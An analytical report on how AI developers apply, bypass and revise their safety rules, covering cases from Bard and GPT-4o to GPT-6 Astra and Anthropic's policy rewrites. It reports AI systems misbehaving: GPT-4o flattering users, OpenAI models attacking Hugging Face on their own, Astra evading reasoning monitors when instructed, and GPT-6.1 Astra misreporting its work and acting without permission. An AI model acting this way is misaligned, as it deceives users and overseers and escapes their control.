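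Google had asked its staff to try Bard before the launch. One employee wrote that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and another that its answers about scuba diving could kill someone. In February, an employee posted a message asking the company not to launch. Nearly 7,000 colleagues viewed it, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

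As far as outsiders know, Google's rule was a set of scores for how ready a product was in categories such as fairness and child safety. In December 2022 Jen Gennai, who led the Responsible Innovation team, told her staff that they might have to compromise to release products faster. She said child safety still had to reach 100%, but "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for fairness, instead of 99%. Bloomberg didn't report how Google calculated the scores or what Bard scored. If the fairness score was the share of tests that a product passed, lowering the requirement from 99% to 80% would allow 20 times as many failures.

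In March, members of Gennai's team concluded in a risk evaluation that Bard wasn't ready and could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled them. Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added risks to the reviewers' list and sent the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

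Both accounts could be true. It matters whether the senior leaders saw the reviewers' conclusion that Bard was not ready or only the list of risks. Every new product has such a list, so a vice president could read a long one and still think the reviewers were content. If the leaders knew the conclusion, they made a decision that was theirs to make. If they saw only the list, the objection reached no one above the head of the review team.

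As Gennai describes it, the launch looks most like an exception, with substitute safeguards but no published end date. Google's use of the word "experiment" for Bard makes the launch harder to classify. According to employees, Google's leaders thought the public might forgive a product's faults if the company called it an experiment. They seem to have had this idea by December, so nobody invented the label to escape the March evaluation. The label would exempt Bard from the ordinary rules only if Google had a separate standard for experiments, and there is no sign that it did. The lower fairness score would have been a revision if Google had adopted it for every product, but Gennai only suggested it in a meeting.

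Two employees said Google's ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except for sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children, and some work for cloud customers. If Bard's review was voluntary, Google could ignore the result without breaking a rule or granting an exception. Google told Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a top priority, and some employees thought the company had tested Bard enough and that Bard was safer than its rivals.

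### GPT-4 in India

Bard's reviewers were able to object, but Microsoft apparently did not consult reviewers when it tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India.

Microsoft and OpenAI have a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose procedures date from 2021. According to Microsoft, they agreed on capability thresholds that trigger a review before a model's "first release or downstream deployment". Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, reports that a New Yorker investigation found Microsoft ran a test in India without the safety board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, didn't mention the test at an OpenAI board meeting, and Tasha McCauley, then a director, heard about it informally afterwards. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the episode was "kind of completely ignored".

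Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first told The New York Times that the India tests hadn't used GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had. Fortune (2023) had already reported that users in India appeared to have used the Bing chatbot months before February 2023, when it told a New York Times columnist that it was in love with him. Those users could see that the chatbot behaved strangely, but they couldn't have known which model it ran on.

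Madhyamam's summary is second-hand and a little puzzling. It reports that OpenAI advised against a test, but also that OpenAI's leadership didn't know about the test. Perhaps the advice came from more junior staff.

The India test is more accurately described as a bypass than as an exception or an exclusion from scope. Someone has to request an exception and someone has to grant it, and neither seems to have happened. Microsoft might have argued that the test was out of scope because a small trial wasn't a "release". Companies often try new software on a small share of their users, and a safety board that had to approve every trial would soon have a long queue. But "downstream deployment" seems to cover putting a model into a public search engine, and nobody has produced a document from before the test in which Microsoft made that argument.

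Microsoft names GPT-4 among the models that went through the joint review. This may well be true, because the board could have reviewed it before the public launch, but a reader with only Microsoft's description would assume that the review came before anyone outside the companies used the model.

### An update that flattered its users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published in May 2025, describes a case in which the company overruled its own testers. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

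OpenAI's update scored well in automated tests, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It relied on the test and trial results and released the update despite the testers' concerns, which it later called the wrong decision.

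The users' approval was weak evidence on this point because people often enjoy flattery. Someone who tells a chatbot he is about to quit his job and put his savings into a friend's restaurant may give a higher rating to the version that calls him brave.

OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged flattery, but OpenAI had not made this a requirement for release. The update therefore didn't fail any formal check or need an exception. OpenAI misjudged the evidence by giving the testers' impressions less weight than the measurements. It then changed its procedure so that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even if nobody could measure them precisely.

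The model's first launch, in May 2024, had caused a different dispute, which employees made public. Three people told reporters anonymously that some of OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressure to rush new tests for catastrophic risks in order to meet the launch date. According to the Sun Journal, OpenAI had invited employees to a party for the model before the testing began. The invitation doesn't prove that the result was fixed, but it could have made testers reluctant to report a problem that would delay the launch. The tests did take place, so this was neither a bypass nor an exception, but if the account is right, OpenAI gave staff less time than they needed to apply the rule.

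### Meta's chatbot standards

Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist approved standards that allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with a child, Reuters reported in August 2025. The standards, an internal document of more than 200 pages, set out what the chatbots could say and gave examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers. They did not allow a chatbot to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

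Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples were wrong and contradicted company policy, and admitted that Meta had enforced its rules inconsistently.

A product team whose chatbot flirted with a 14-year-old could have passed a check against these examples without an exception, a lenient reviewer or a claim that the product was only a preview. If Meta's general policies did forbid such conversations, as Stone suggested, the company had misinterpreted them when it wrote the examples into its rules. Either way, Meta revised the rules for later projects when it removed the examples.

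An example can help employees apply a general guideline, but a mistake in it can spread to every product that relies on it, and a reviewer who follows the document carefully will repeat that mistake. The people who approved Meta's standards may not have read every example in the 200 pages, or they may have read these examples and thought they were acceptable, which would be more worrying. The published record doesn't show which is true.

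### A police request that Microsoft refused

Broad rules can also stop a project. A local police department in California asked Microsoft for real-time facial recognition on body cameras and patrol-car cameras. Microsoft turned the request down as "premature", according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*, which summarises one of Microsoft's own reports. Microsoft said the review had helped persuade it that facial recognition needed public debate and regulation by lawmakers.

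Microsoft said it refused projects like this one because they were "not sufficiently aligned" with its principles and its Responsible AI Standard. It didn't cite a maximum error rate that the system had exceeded, so the decision was an interpretation of general guidelines, and it blocked a sale. This is some evidence against the view that companies keep their rules vague so that they can approve whatever they like.

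The account is only modest evidence because it comes entirely from Microsoft, which doesn't name the department or publish the reviewers' full reasoning. The request closely resembles the traffic-stop case in Microsoft's training lesson. If they are the same case, the short version leaves out the trial that reviewers approved for prisons, which makes Microsoft look stricter than it was.

The refusal probably didn't cost Microsoft much either. A sale to one local police department is worth far less than a chatbot that a company believes it needs to protect its search business, so reviewers who can stop such a sale may not be able to stop a flagship product.

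### A disputed reading of OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has affected several flagship launches. The first dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released on 5 February 2026. The accompanying safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), treated the model as having High capability in cybersecurity, which the company had not done for any earlier launch.

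The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that this rating required special safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions, for instance by deceiving them. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place. OpenAI answered that they were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

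*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its own wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report. OpenAI also had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on indirect ones. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The dispute had legal consequences because California's law on AI safety frameworks had taken effect in January. The state's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

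OpenAI seems to have kept to its narrow reading even when it became a burden. The company published that reading along with the model that benefited from it, which looks convenient, but how it applied the reading afterwards is a fairer test. Seven months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the framework required safeguards even for internal use because of Astra's cyber capabilities and its ability to act autonomously. This is the same two-part test, and this time the model met both parts.

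The two OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July reportedly worked on their own for days. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026), Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project asked where the safeguards were, since these models clearly had long-range autonomy. Several experts quoted there also thought that the models had reached Critical, the highest level in OpenAI's framework. Johnston conceded that the definition of Critical left room for doubt, because it requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI promised a technical report but didn't say whether the models met the threshold.

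### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a new model that had played no part in the attack. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates this conclusion to the previous evening. The company paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring for dangerous actions whenever the model worked as an agent. A White House official confirmed that OpenAI had voluntarily told the government it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

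OpenAI had also paused some of its training for two weeks, but it later attributed this to the Hugging Face attack, so the framework doesn't account for the whole slowdown. The company had just been publicly embarrassed, and its leaders might have slowed Astra even without a written policy. On 18 August a significant number of Astra projects were still on hold, and ten days later OpenAI restarted a large training run that it had held back.

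The evidence for the rating was strong but open to dispute. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a widely used browser to attack and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and after another 12 hours it broke into the official release. It also took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

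OpenAI chose the stricter reading of the threshold for a Critical rating, which refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". Anyone there who wanted a lower rating could have cited Irregular's result and argued that one browser and one operating system weren't many. A Critical rating may have some advertising value, but it also brought more work and a later launch.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, just under four weeks after the first announcement. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got access first and that paying customers would get it within days. Only a small group of testers got the most advanced cybersecurity functions.

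According to the system card, the decision went through the framework's usual steps, and OpenAI's leaders found the safeguards sufficient. The published summary of the internal safeguards report leaves out details useful to attackers. It doesn't reproduce the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, so outsiders can't check whether the leaders followed it in full.

They accepted some risk that OpenAI itself had measured. One of Astra's main safeguards is monitoring software that checks the model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote there, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when researchers told it to. OpenAI pointed out that Astra was also less likely to break security rules in its other tests. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures didn't prove the model was reliable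 in every setting.

According to the public record, OpenAI applied its rule to Astra and didn't grant an exception. The review changed when and how the company released the model.

OpenAI went further with the next version. In late September it cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including some for honesty, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, told The Wall Street Journal that the model fell short of internal standards. It sometimes misreported what it had done, carried on with tasks without the user's permission, and tried to use outside tools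 even when this was risky. 杨 (2026), in *消息称 OpenAI 取消发布 AI 模型 GPT‑6.1 Astra*, a Chinese summary of the interview, adds that the decision came just before OpenAI's developer conference, where the company usually shows new products. That was an especially awkward time to cancel a launch, so this is better evidence of an effective review than the police case. But the internal standards aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell.

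### Which decisions become public

How the public learned of each decision is closely related to how the decision turned out.

| Decision | What happened | Kind of decision | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard | Google launched despite a negative evaluation | Probably an exception, under the label "experiment" | Employees and internal documents |
| GPT-4 in India | Microsoft went ahead without the joint board | A bypass, or at best an unstated exclusion from scope | Insiders and journalists |
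| GPT-4o update, 2025 | OpenAI launched despite testers' doubts | Interpretation of the evidence, followed by a revision | OpenAI's account, after a visible failure |
| Meta's chatbot standards | Reviewers approved harmful examples | Faulty interpretation written into the rules, followed by a revision | A leaked document |
| California police request | Microsoft refused | Interpretation of general guidelines | Microsoft's report |
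| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI launched without the disputed safeguards | A narrow reading | OpenAI's safety report and a watchdog's complaint |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI slowed development and release | Application of the rule, with no exception on record | OpenAI's announcements |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI cancelled the launch | Application of internal standards | OpenAI's head of safety, in an interview |

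Employees leaked or described decisions that worried them, but they have little reason to risk their jobs to reveal that a review went well. Companies announced decisions that made them look careful. They have little reason to publish an evaluation that their leaders ignored unless users have already noticed the result, as they had with GPT-4o's flattery.

A tally of well-known cases can't show how often reviews hold or are overruled. Suppose reviewers at each of two companies stop 40 launches in a year, and senior leaders overrule them on ten other launches at the first company and 100 at the second. Each company publicises two of the refusals. Two overruled cases leak from the first company, and only two leak from the second because its employees are more afraid of being caught. Outsiders then see two refusals and two overruled reviews at both companies.

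It is realistic to assume that employees who leak fear being caught. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. The three dispute this, and one says he was told he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by supporters of AI whistleblowers, accuses OpenAI of policing its staff more strictly than its own conduct and points out that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced it. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may have made other employees less willing to talk, so fewer leaks in a year wouldn't necessarily mean fewer failures.

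The known cases are also unusually important. Most involve famous chatbots or models, because journalists and readers care about them. Even a complete failure in the review of an invoice-sorting tool could go unreported.

Routine exceptions are the least visible. If a vice president gives a team six more weeks to repair a delete button in a phone app, the decision is too minor to be leaked or included in an annual report. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often she grants such exceptions or how often she enforces the new deadlines. None of the eight decisions in the table is a routine exception.

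## Why the guidelines keep changing, and what that costs

There is almost no public record of routine exceptions, but revisions to a published policy are easy to follow because developers date each version and often list what changed. The records are best for frontier safety frameworks. Microsoft mostly gives only the years in which it revised its internal Standard.

### How often the rules change

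The table compares five AI policies with WCAG. The average gap between versions is the time from the first one listed to the latest, divided by the number of intervals.

| Policy | Versions | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| WCAG 2 | 2008, 2018, 2023 | About 7.4 years |
| Google's AI Principles | June 2018, February 2025 | 6.7 years (one interval) |
| Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard | 2019, 2022, rewritten in 2025–26. Generative-AI requirements added in 2023 and further guidance in 2024 and 2025 | About 3.5 years between full versions, or 1.4 counting the additions |
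| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | 18 December 2023, 15 April 2025. Rewrite announced on 18 August 2026 | 16 months (one interval) |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024, 4 February 2025, 22 September 2025, 17 April 2026 | 7.7 months |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023, 15 October 2024, 31 March 2025, 14 May 2025, 24 February 2026, 2 April 2026, 29 April 2026, 26 May 2026, 8 July 2026 | 4.2 months |

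Anthropic's nine versions span 1,023 days, an average of 128 days between versions. The average gap between WCAG versions is about 21 times as long.

The time between revisions varies a lot around these averages. Anthropic waited 13 months before its first revision, but published four revisions between April and July 2026. If we count only its two full rewrites, the gap is about 15 months, close to OpenAI's. It is also hard to tell from a new version number how much has changed. OpenAI published a second version of its framework in 2025, but Axios reported in August 2026 that most of the framework still dated from 2023.

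Broad principles last longer than specific ones. Microsoft has kept the same principles through every version of its Standard, probably because a sentence about treating people fairly contains little that can go out of date. Google's principles lasted almost seven years before it removed the most specific part, a list of things it would not build.

### Why companies revise their rules

Some revisions respond to new capabilities, as Microsoft's extra guidance did in 2024 and 2025. Microsoft explains that developers used to assess risk mainly for one model with known training data and a defined use. But an agent may combine several models with outside tools, remember earlier sessions and take a series of actions, so a team can test each part and still miss how the parts behave together.

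Other revisions follow incidents. When an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI's monitoring was not running on it, because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, describes the new monitoring, which checks every token (a word or part of a word) and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. It adds about 20% to the computing needed. OpenAI made the monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its most capable models while it was still rewriting its framework, so the published text did not yet reflect its practice. OpenAI said the changes were part of a wider tightening and not simply a reaction to the breach.

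Companies also find that their own rules don't work as written. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short during the policy's first year. In one case, it finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic said the delay had produced better tests, and it extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed work. The delay was trivial and the reason sensible, but relaxing a rule after missing it is a risky habit, since a company could use the same reasoning after a serious miss.

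Anthropic has clarified one of its thresholds twice since February 2026. The threshold concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, and one test is whether the rate of progress has doubled. Some readers could not tell whether this meant twice the progress in AI's abilities or twice the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic chose the first meaning. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year. Twice the rate means two years' progress in one, so computing power would grow 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

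In July, Anthropic settled a harder case, in which progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI tools, and the tools bring it back to normal. Although AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would otherwise have been, Anthropic decided that this does not cross the threshold, because the trend isn't accelerating. The definition matters because some of Anthropic's obligations start at this threshold, including outside review of any risk report that it has heavily redacted.

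Anthropic could have settled both questions privately, as interpretations of its policy. The policy would then have looked more stable in the table, but outsiders would have known less about what it meant. A long list of versions may therefore mean that a company writes its interpretations down.

New laws are another reason for revision. Microsoft says it analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws while rewriting its Standard. Law may also have led OpenAI to return to a subject it had dropped. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI published its separate document on legal requirements, which covers harmful manipulation, one of four risks that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to assess.

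Finally, companies revise their rules because of competition, as with OpenAI's clause on rivals with weaker safeguards. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework also relies more on automated tests to speed up product development, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). Competition was also Anthropic's main reason for rewriting its policy in 2026.

### How Microsoft tries to contain change

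Microsoft designed its rewritten Standard so that one part could change without affecting the rest. The Standard now has a Developer Chapter for AI that Microsoft builds and a Deployer Chapter for other companies' AI applications that Microsoft uses. A personnel department that buys software to sort job applications, for example, would follow the Deployer Chapter. If a new law placed duties on employers who use such software, Microsoft could amend that chapter without changing the rules for its own engineers.

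The Developer Chapter has separate requirements for models, for the platform services on which people build AI products, and for finished applications. Each of the three has core requirements that always apply. The first is to "know" the technology, which means working out whether its capabilities or uses call for extra checks. These checks, called scenario requirements, cover situations such as agents, frontier models and sensitive interactions.

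One set of scenario requirements, the Sensitive Interactions Policy, covers chatbots that remember their users. Product teams must use techniques to prevent a chatbot from behaving too much like a person, and must set boundaries that help users avoid becoming emotionally entangled with it. Young users get stronger protection. Microsoft's safeguards in consumer products include filters for harmful content, prepared responses when someone mentions suicide, age limits, and parental controls.

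Suppose one team is building an assistant for expense claims and another is building a study companion that remembers teenagers' worries about school. If new research showed that some chatbot behaviors make lonely teenagers more dependent, Microsoft could replace only its rules for sensitive interactions. The study companion's team would have to redesign its product, while the expenses team could carry on. If Microsoft had a single set of rules for all products, both teams would have to read the new version to find out whether it affected them.

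The design depends on teams recognising which scenarios apply to them. If the expenses team later adds small talk and a memory for personal details but doesn't report the change, it won't receive the new rules. A product can also fall under several scenarios, and someone has to notice if their requirements conflict.

Scenario requirements still need interpretation. It is easy to tell a chatbot's polite phrase, such as "I'm sorry to hear that", from a claim to have feelings, such as "I missed you". It is harder to say whether a companion may use a human name or ask how yesterday's exam went. Microsoft can change the policy faster than it could change the whole Standard, but if it does, reviewers will have less time to build up decisions on such questions.

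### What each change costs inside a company

More than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on the new Standard, and Microsoft then had to teach it. More than 3,000 engineers attended workshops on new ways to identify the risks of agents. Assuming each spent half a day there, the workshops took more than 1,500 working days, or about seven years of one person's work. Microsoft would have needed some of this training anyway, because agents were new, but each further revision makes part of the earlier training out of date.

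Past decisions also become less useful when the guidelines change. About three-quarters of the sensitive-use cases Microsoft has handled since 2019 came in before July 2025, so reviewers decided them under earlier rules, and their reasons may no longer hold.

Projects can also start under one version and finish under another. A policy that changes as often as Anthropic's would be revised about twice during a nine-month project. At WCAG's pace, only about one in ten such projects would overlap with a new version. These are averages, and many of Anthropic's revisions would not affect a given project, but frequent changes give a product team a reason to put off reading the rules until just before launch.

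When guidelines change, a company has to decide which version applies to unfinished projects. Judging a project by the version in force when it began lets the team plan and discourages reviewers from adding demands late. But an AI companion for teenagers shouldn't launch without protection against self-harm just because its team started a month before the rule. A company could reasonably apply new rules on serious harm immediately and give teams until their next release to meet the others. Accessibility laws usually avoid the problem by specifying which version of a standard applies and setting a date for compliance.

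The company that Moharana and colleagues studied was updating its guidelines, which may partly explain why staff were unsure what the rules covered. But the study can't separate the effects of the update from those of layoffs and reorganisations.

Changing guidelines also create a problem for outsiders, to whom a published commitment is useful if it still binds the company when it becomes hard to keep. Companies generally keep the right to revise their policies, and both OpenAI (2023) and Anthropic have described theirs as a "living document". Revisions are hardest to judge when they remove a constraint shortly before it would have applied.

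### A footnote changed eight days before a launch

Anthropic used to group its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third, ASL-3, included stronger security against theft of a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it. Until May 2025, Anthropic's policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats this security had to withstand. On 14 May, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. On 22 May, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards.

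Anthropic called the revision minor and gave its reasons in the changelog. It argued that the danger from chemical and biological weapons at this level comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It considered a universal jailbreak (a method of getting past the safeguards on almost any question) a more likely cause of this than an employee stealing the weights, which few employees could do. For the other threshold that required ASL-3, Anthropic was mainly worried about AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't require stealing the weights.

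Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected at the time that Anthropic had quietly lowered its standard just before it had to meet it. The changelog's reasoning also has a weak point, because a single thief who posted the weights online would give large numbers of people an unprotected model too. Anthropic could fix a jailbreak within days but could never recall a leaked copy. The argument therefore depends on insider theft being much less likely than a jailbreak, and the changelog gives no estimate of either.

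Anthropic may still be right. It is extremely hard to protect a model from skilled employees who need access to it for their work, and the money might do more good elsewhere. The revision also applied to later models, so it was more than an exception for Opus 4. But outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have met the old wording on 22 May. Anthropic could have answered this by publishing its assessment under both versions.

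Google DeepMind moved in the other direction in April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, reports that the company raised its security standard for misuse risks by adding measures against insider threats and well-resourced groups outside government. The two companies' standards differ too much to rank on this point alone, but Google DeepMind evidently thought it could promise security against insiders.

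### Anthropic withdraws a promise to stop

GovAI, an AI governance research centre, explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the original Responsible Scaling Policy centred on a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without such safeguards.

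The rewrite of 24 February 2026 split this commitment into recommendations for what the whole industry should do at each capability threshold and a separate list of what Anthropic itself plans to do. Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

The difference is clearest for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even a leading state could not use or steal such a model to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels on a scale from RAND, a research organisation. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, test its models' behaviour systematically and publish the findings. It could complete this plan without reaching the recommended level of security.

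Anthropic's reason was that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while the others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The argument is strongest if a pause would have no effect on anyone else. But a leading developer that paused and publicly explained why might persuade a government to act or make its rivals' customers nervous. A promise to pause can also influence competitors before anyone has to keep it. If every developer will be careful only when the others are, none of them has to be careful first.

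Anthropic partly addresses this with conditional commitments. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such a case, it will delay until it can too. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether these conditions hold. The commitments may never apply in a close race between secretive companies.

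Chris Painter of METR told TIME in February that he worried about losing the old thresholds, because without them danger could build up gradually with no single moment that raised the alarm. Anthropic had already found its thresholds hard to apply. Two weeks before it rewrote its policy, it said that it was becoming difficult to rule out that its latest model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. The timing suggests that at least one threshold was close, though the immediate requirement for crossing it under the old policy was a written safety case, not a pause.

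The new policy is stricter about disclosure. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, including noteworthy cases in which its safeguards departed, even temporarily, from its earlier description. That comes close to a public record of exceptions, which few companies offer. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly on the grounds that other developers' models create similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The trust chooses some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company.

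Anthropic has also said it will try not to weaken its published safety goals just because it can't achieve them. It doesn't treat these goals as firm commitments, so critics can fairly complain that it replaced a promise about what it would do with promises about what it would report. Whether that was a bad exchange depends on whether Anthropic would have stopped. If it would have revised the policy just before a pause was due, readers of the old version were relying on a commitment it wouldn't have kept, and the new version at least describes Anthropic's intentions more honestly.

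### Google drops its bans on weapons and surveillance

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018 after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, in which its software helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. The principles set out general aims and listed four kinds of AI that Google would not pursue: technology likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and technology whose purpose violates international law and human rights.

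On 4 February 2025, Google removed its list of bans. The new principles call for human oversight, testing, and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and for developing AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page gives the same date for the second version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which expanded Google's rules on severe risks from advanced models.

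James Manyika, a senior Google executive, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, explained the change in a blog post. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that countries were competing to lead in it. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other aims.

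Human Rights Watch replied that it was worrying for an industry leader to abandon its self-imposed limits, and that the decision showed why voluntary principles can't replace binding law. The revision also made compliance harder to check. Outsiders can often recognise a weapon, but Google itself judges whether a project's benefits "substantially" outweigh its risks, and outsiders can't easily verify that judgement.

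The bans still allowed some military work, and Google said in 2018 that it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. In July 2025, five months after Google removed the bans, the US Defense Department gave Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The old principles might not have stopped Google from accepting, but with the bans gone, it no longer had to explain why they didn't cover such work.

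If Kaplow's argument about costs is right, rules should become more precise as similar cases recur. Google instead replaced a definite ban with a general balancing test. Anthropic also replaced its lists of required safeguards for future models with a duty to make a good argument, because it had found the lists too rigid. That explanation is plausible for abilities that no model has yet, but less convincing for weapons, which Google had understood well enough to ban in 2018. Google's revision therefore fits the cynical account of vague rules better, although a sincere change of mind about working with democratic governments would have produced the same text.

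### What the law asks when a policy changes

Companies have their own procedures for revision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic also promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect. The outside analysis of the latest version of Google DeepMind's framework calls its new governance section "thin" and says the framework still relies on internal judgement.

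California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, or SB 53, added legal duties from January 2026 for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a certain amount of computing. These companies must publish a framework for catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

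The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories with the most capable models must reassess their framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate or that they aren't following it. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why the text changed. METR's outline of a framework that follows the code (2025) has sections on these requirements. The company must give the EU's AI Office the updated text within five business days, but the public may see only a summary.

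| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Regular review | At least once a year | At least every 12 months, or sooner if there are signs of a problem |
| What the company must explain | The justification for a material change | How and why it made any update |
| Who receives the explanation | The public | The AI Office, with a summary for the public where needed |
| Deadline | 30 days after the change | Five business days after the company confirms the update |

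Neither text generally forbids a company from weakening its framework, though the code requires the framework to remain adequate and up to date. California's duty to give reasons would have made little difference to Anthropic's footnote in May 2025, because Anthropic might have argued that the change wasn't material, and it published a reason anyway. The duty should matter more for a company that edits its policy without telling anyone.

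A company can also limit what these duties cover by keeping its voluntary policy separate from its legal compliance document. Anthropic says that it addresses SB 53's definitions in separate compliance frameworks and that its Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary. OpenAI makes a similar separation. If a promise appears only in the voluntary policy, the company may be able to withdraw it without giving the justification that California requires. Separating the documents makes sense, because a company that could be fined for missing any ambitious goal might stop publishing such goals. But readers need to know which document contains a promise before they rely on it.

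Both sets of duties concern severe risks from the most capable models. They don't apply to Google's AI Principles or to most of Microsoft's Standard, so neither would have required Google to explain why it dropped its bans.
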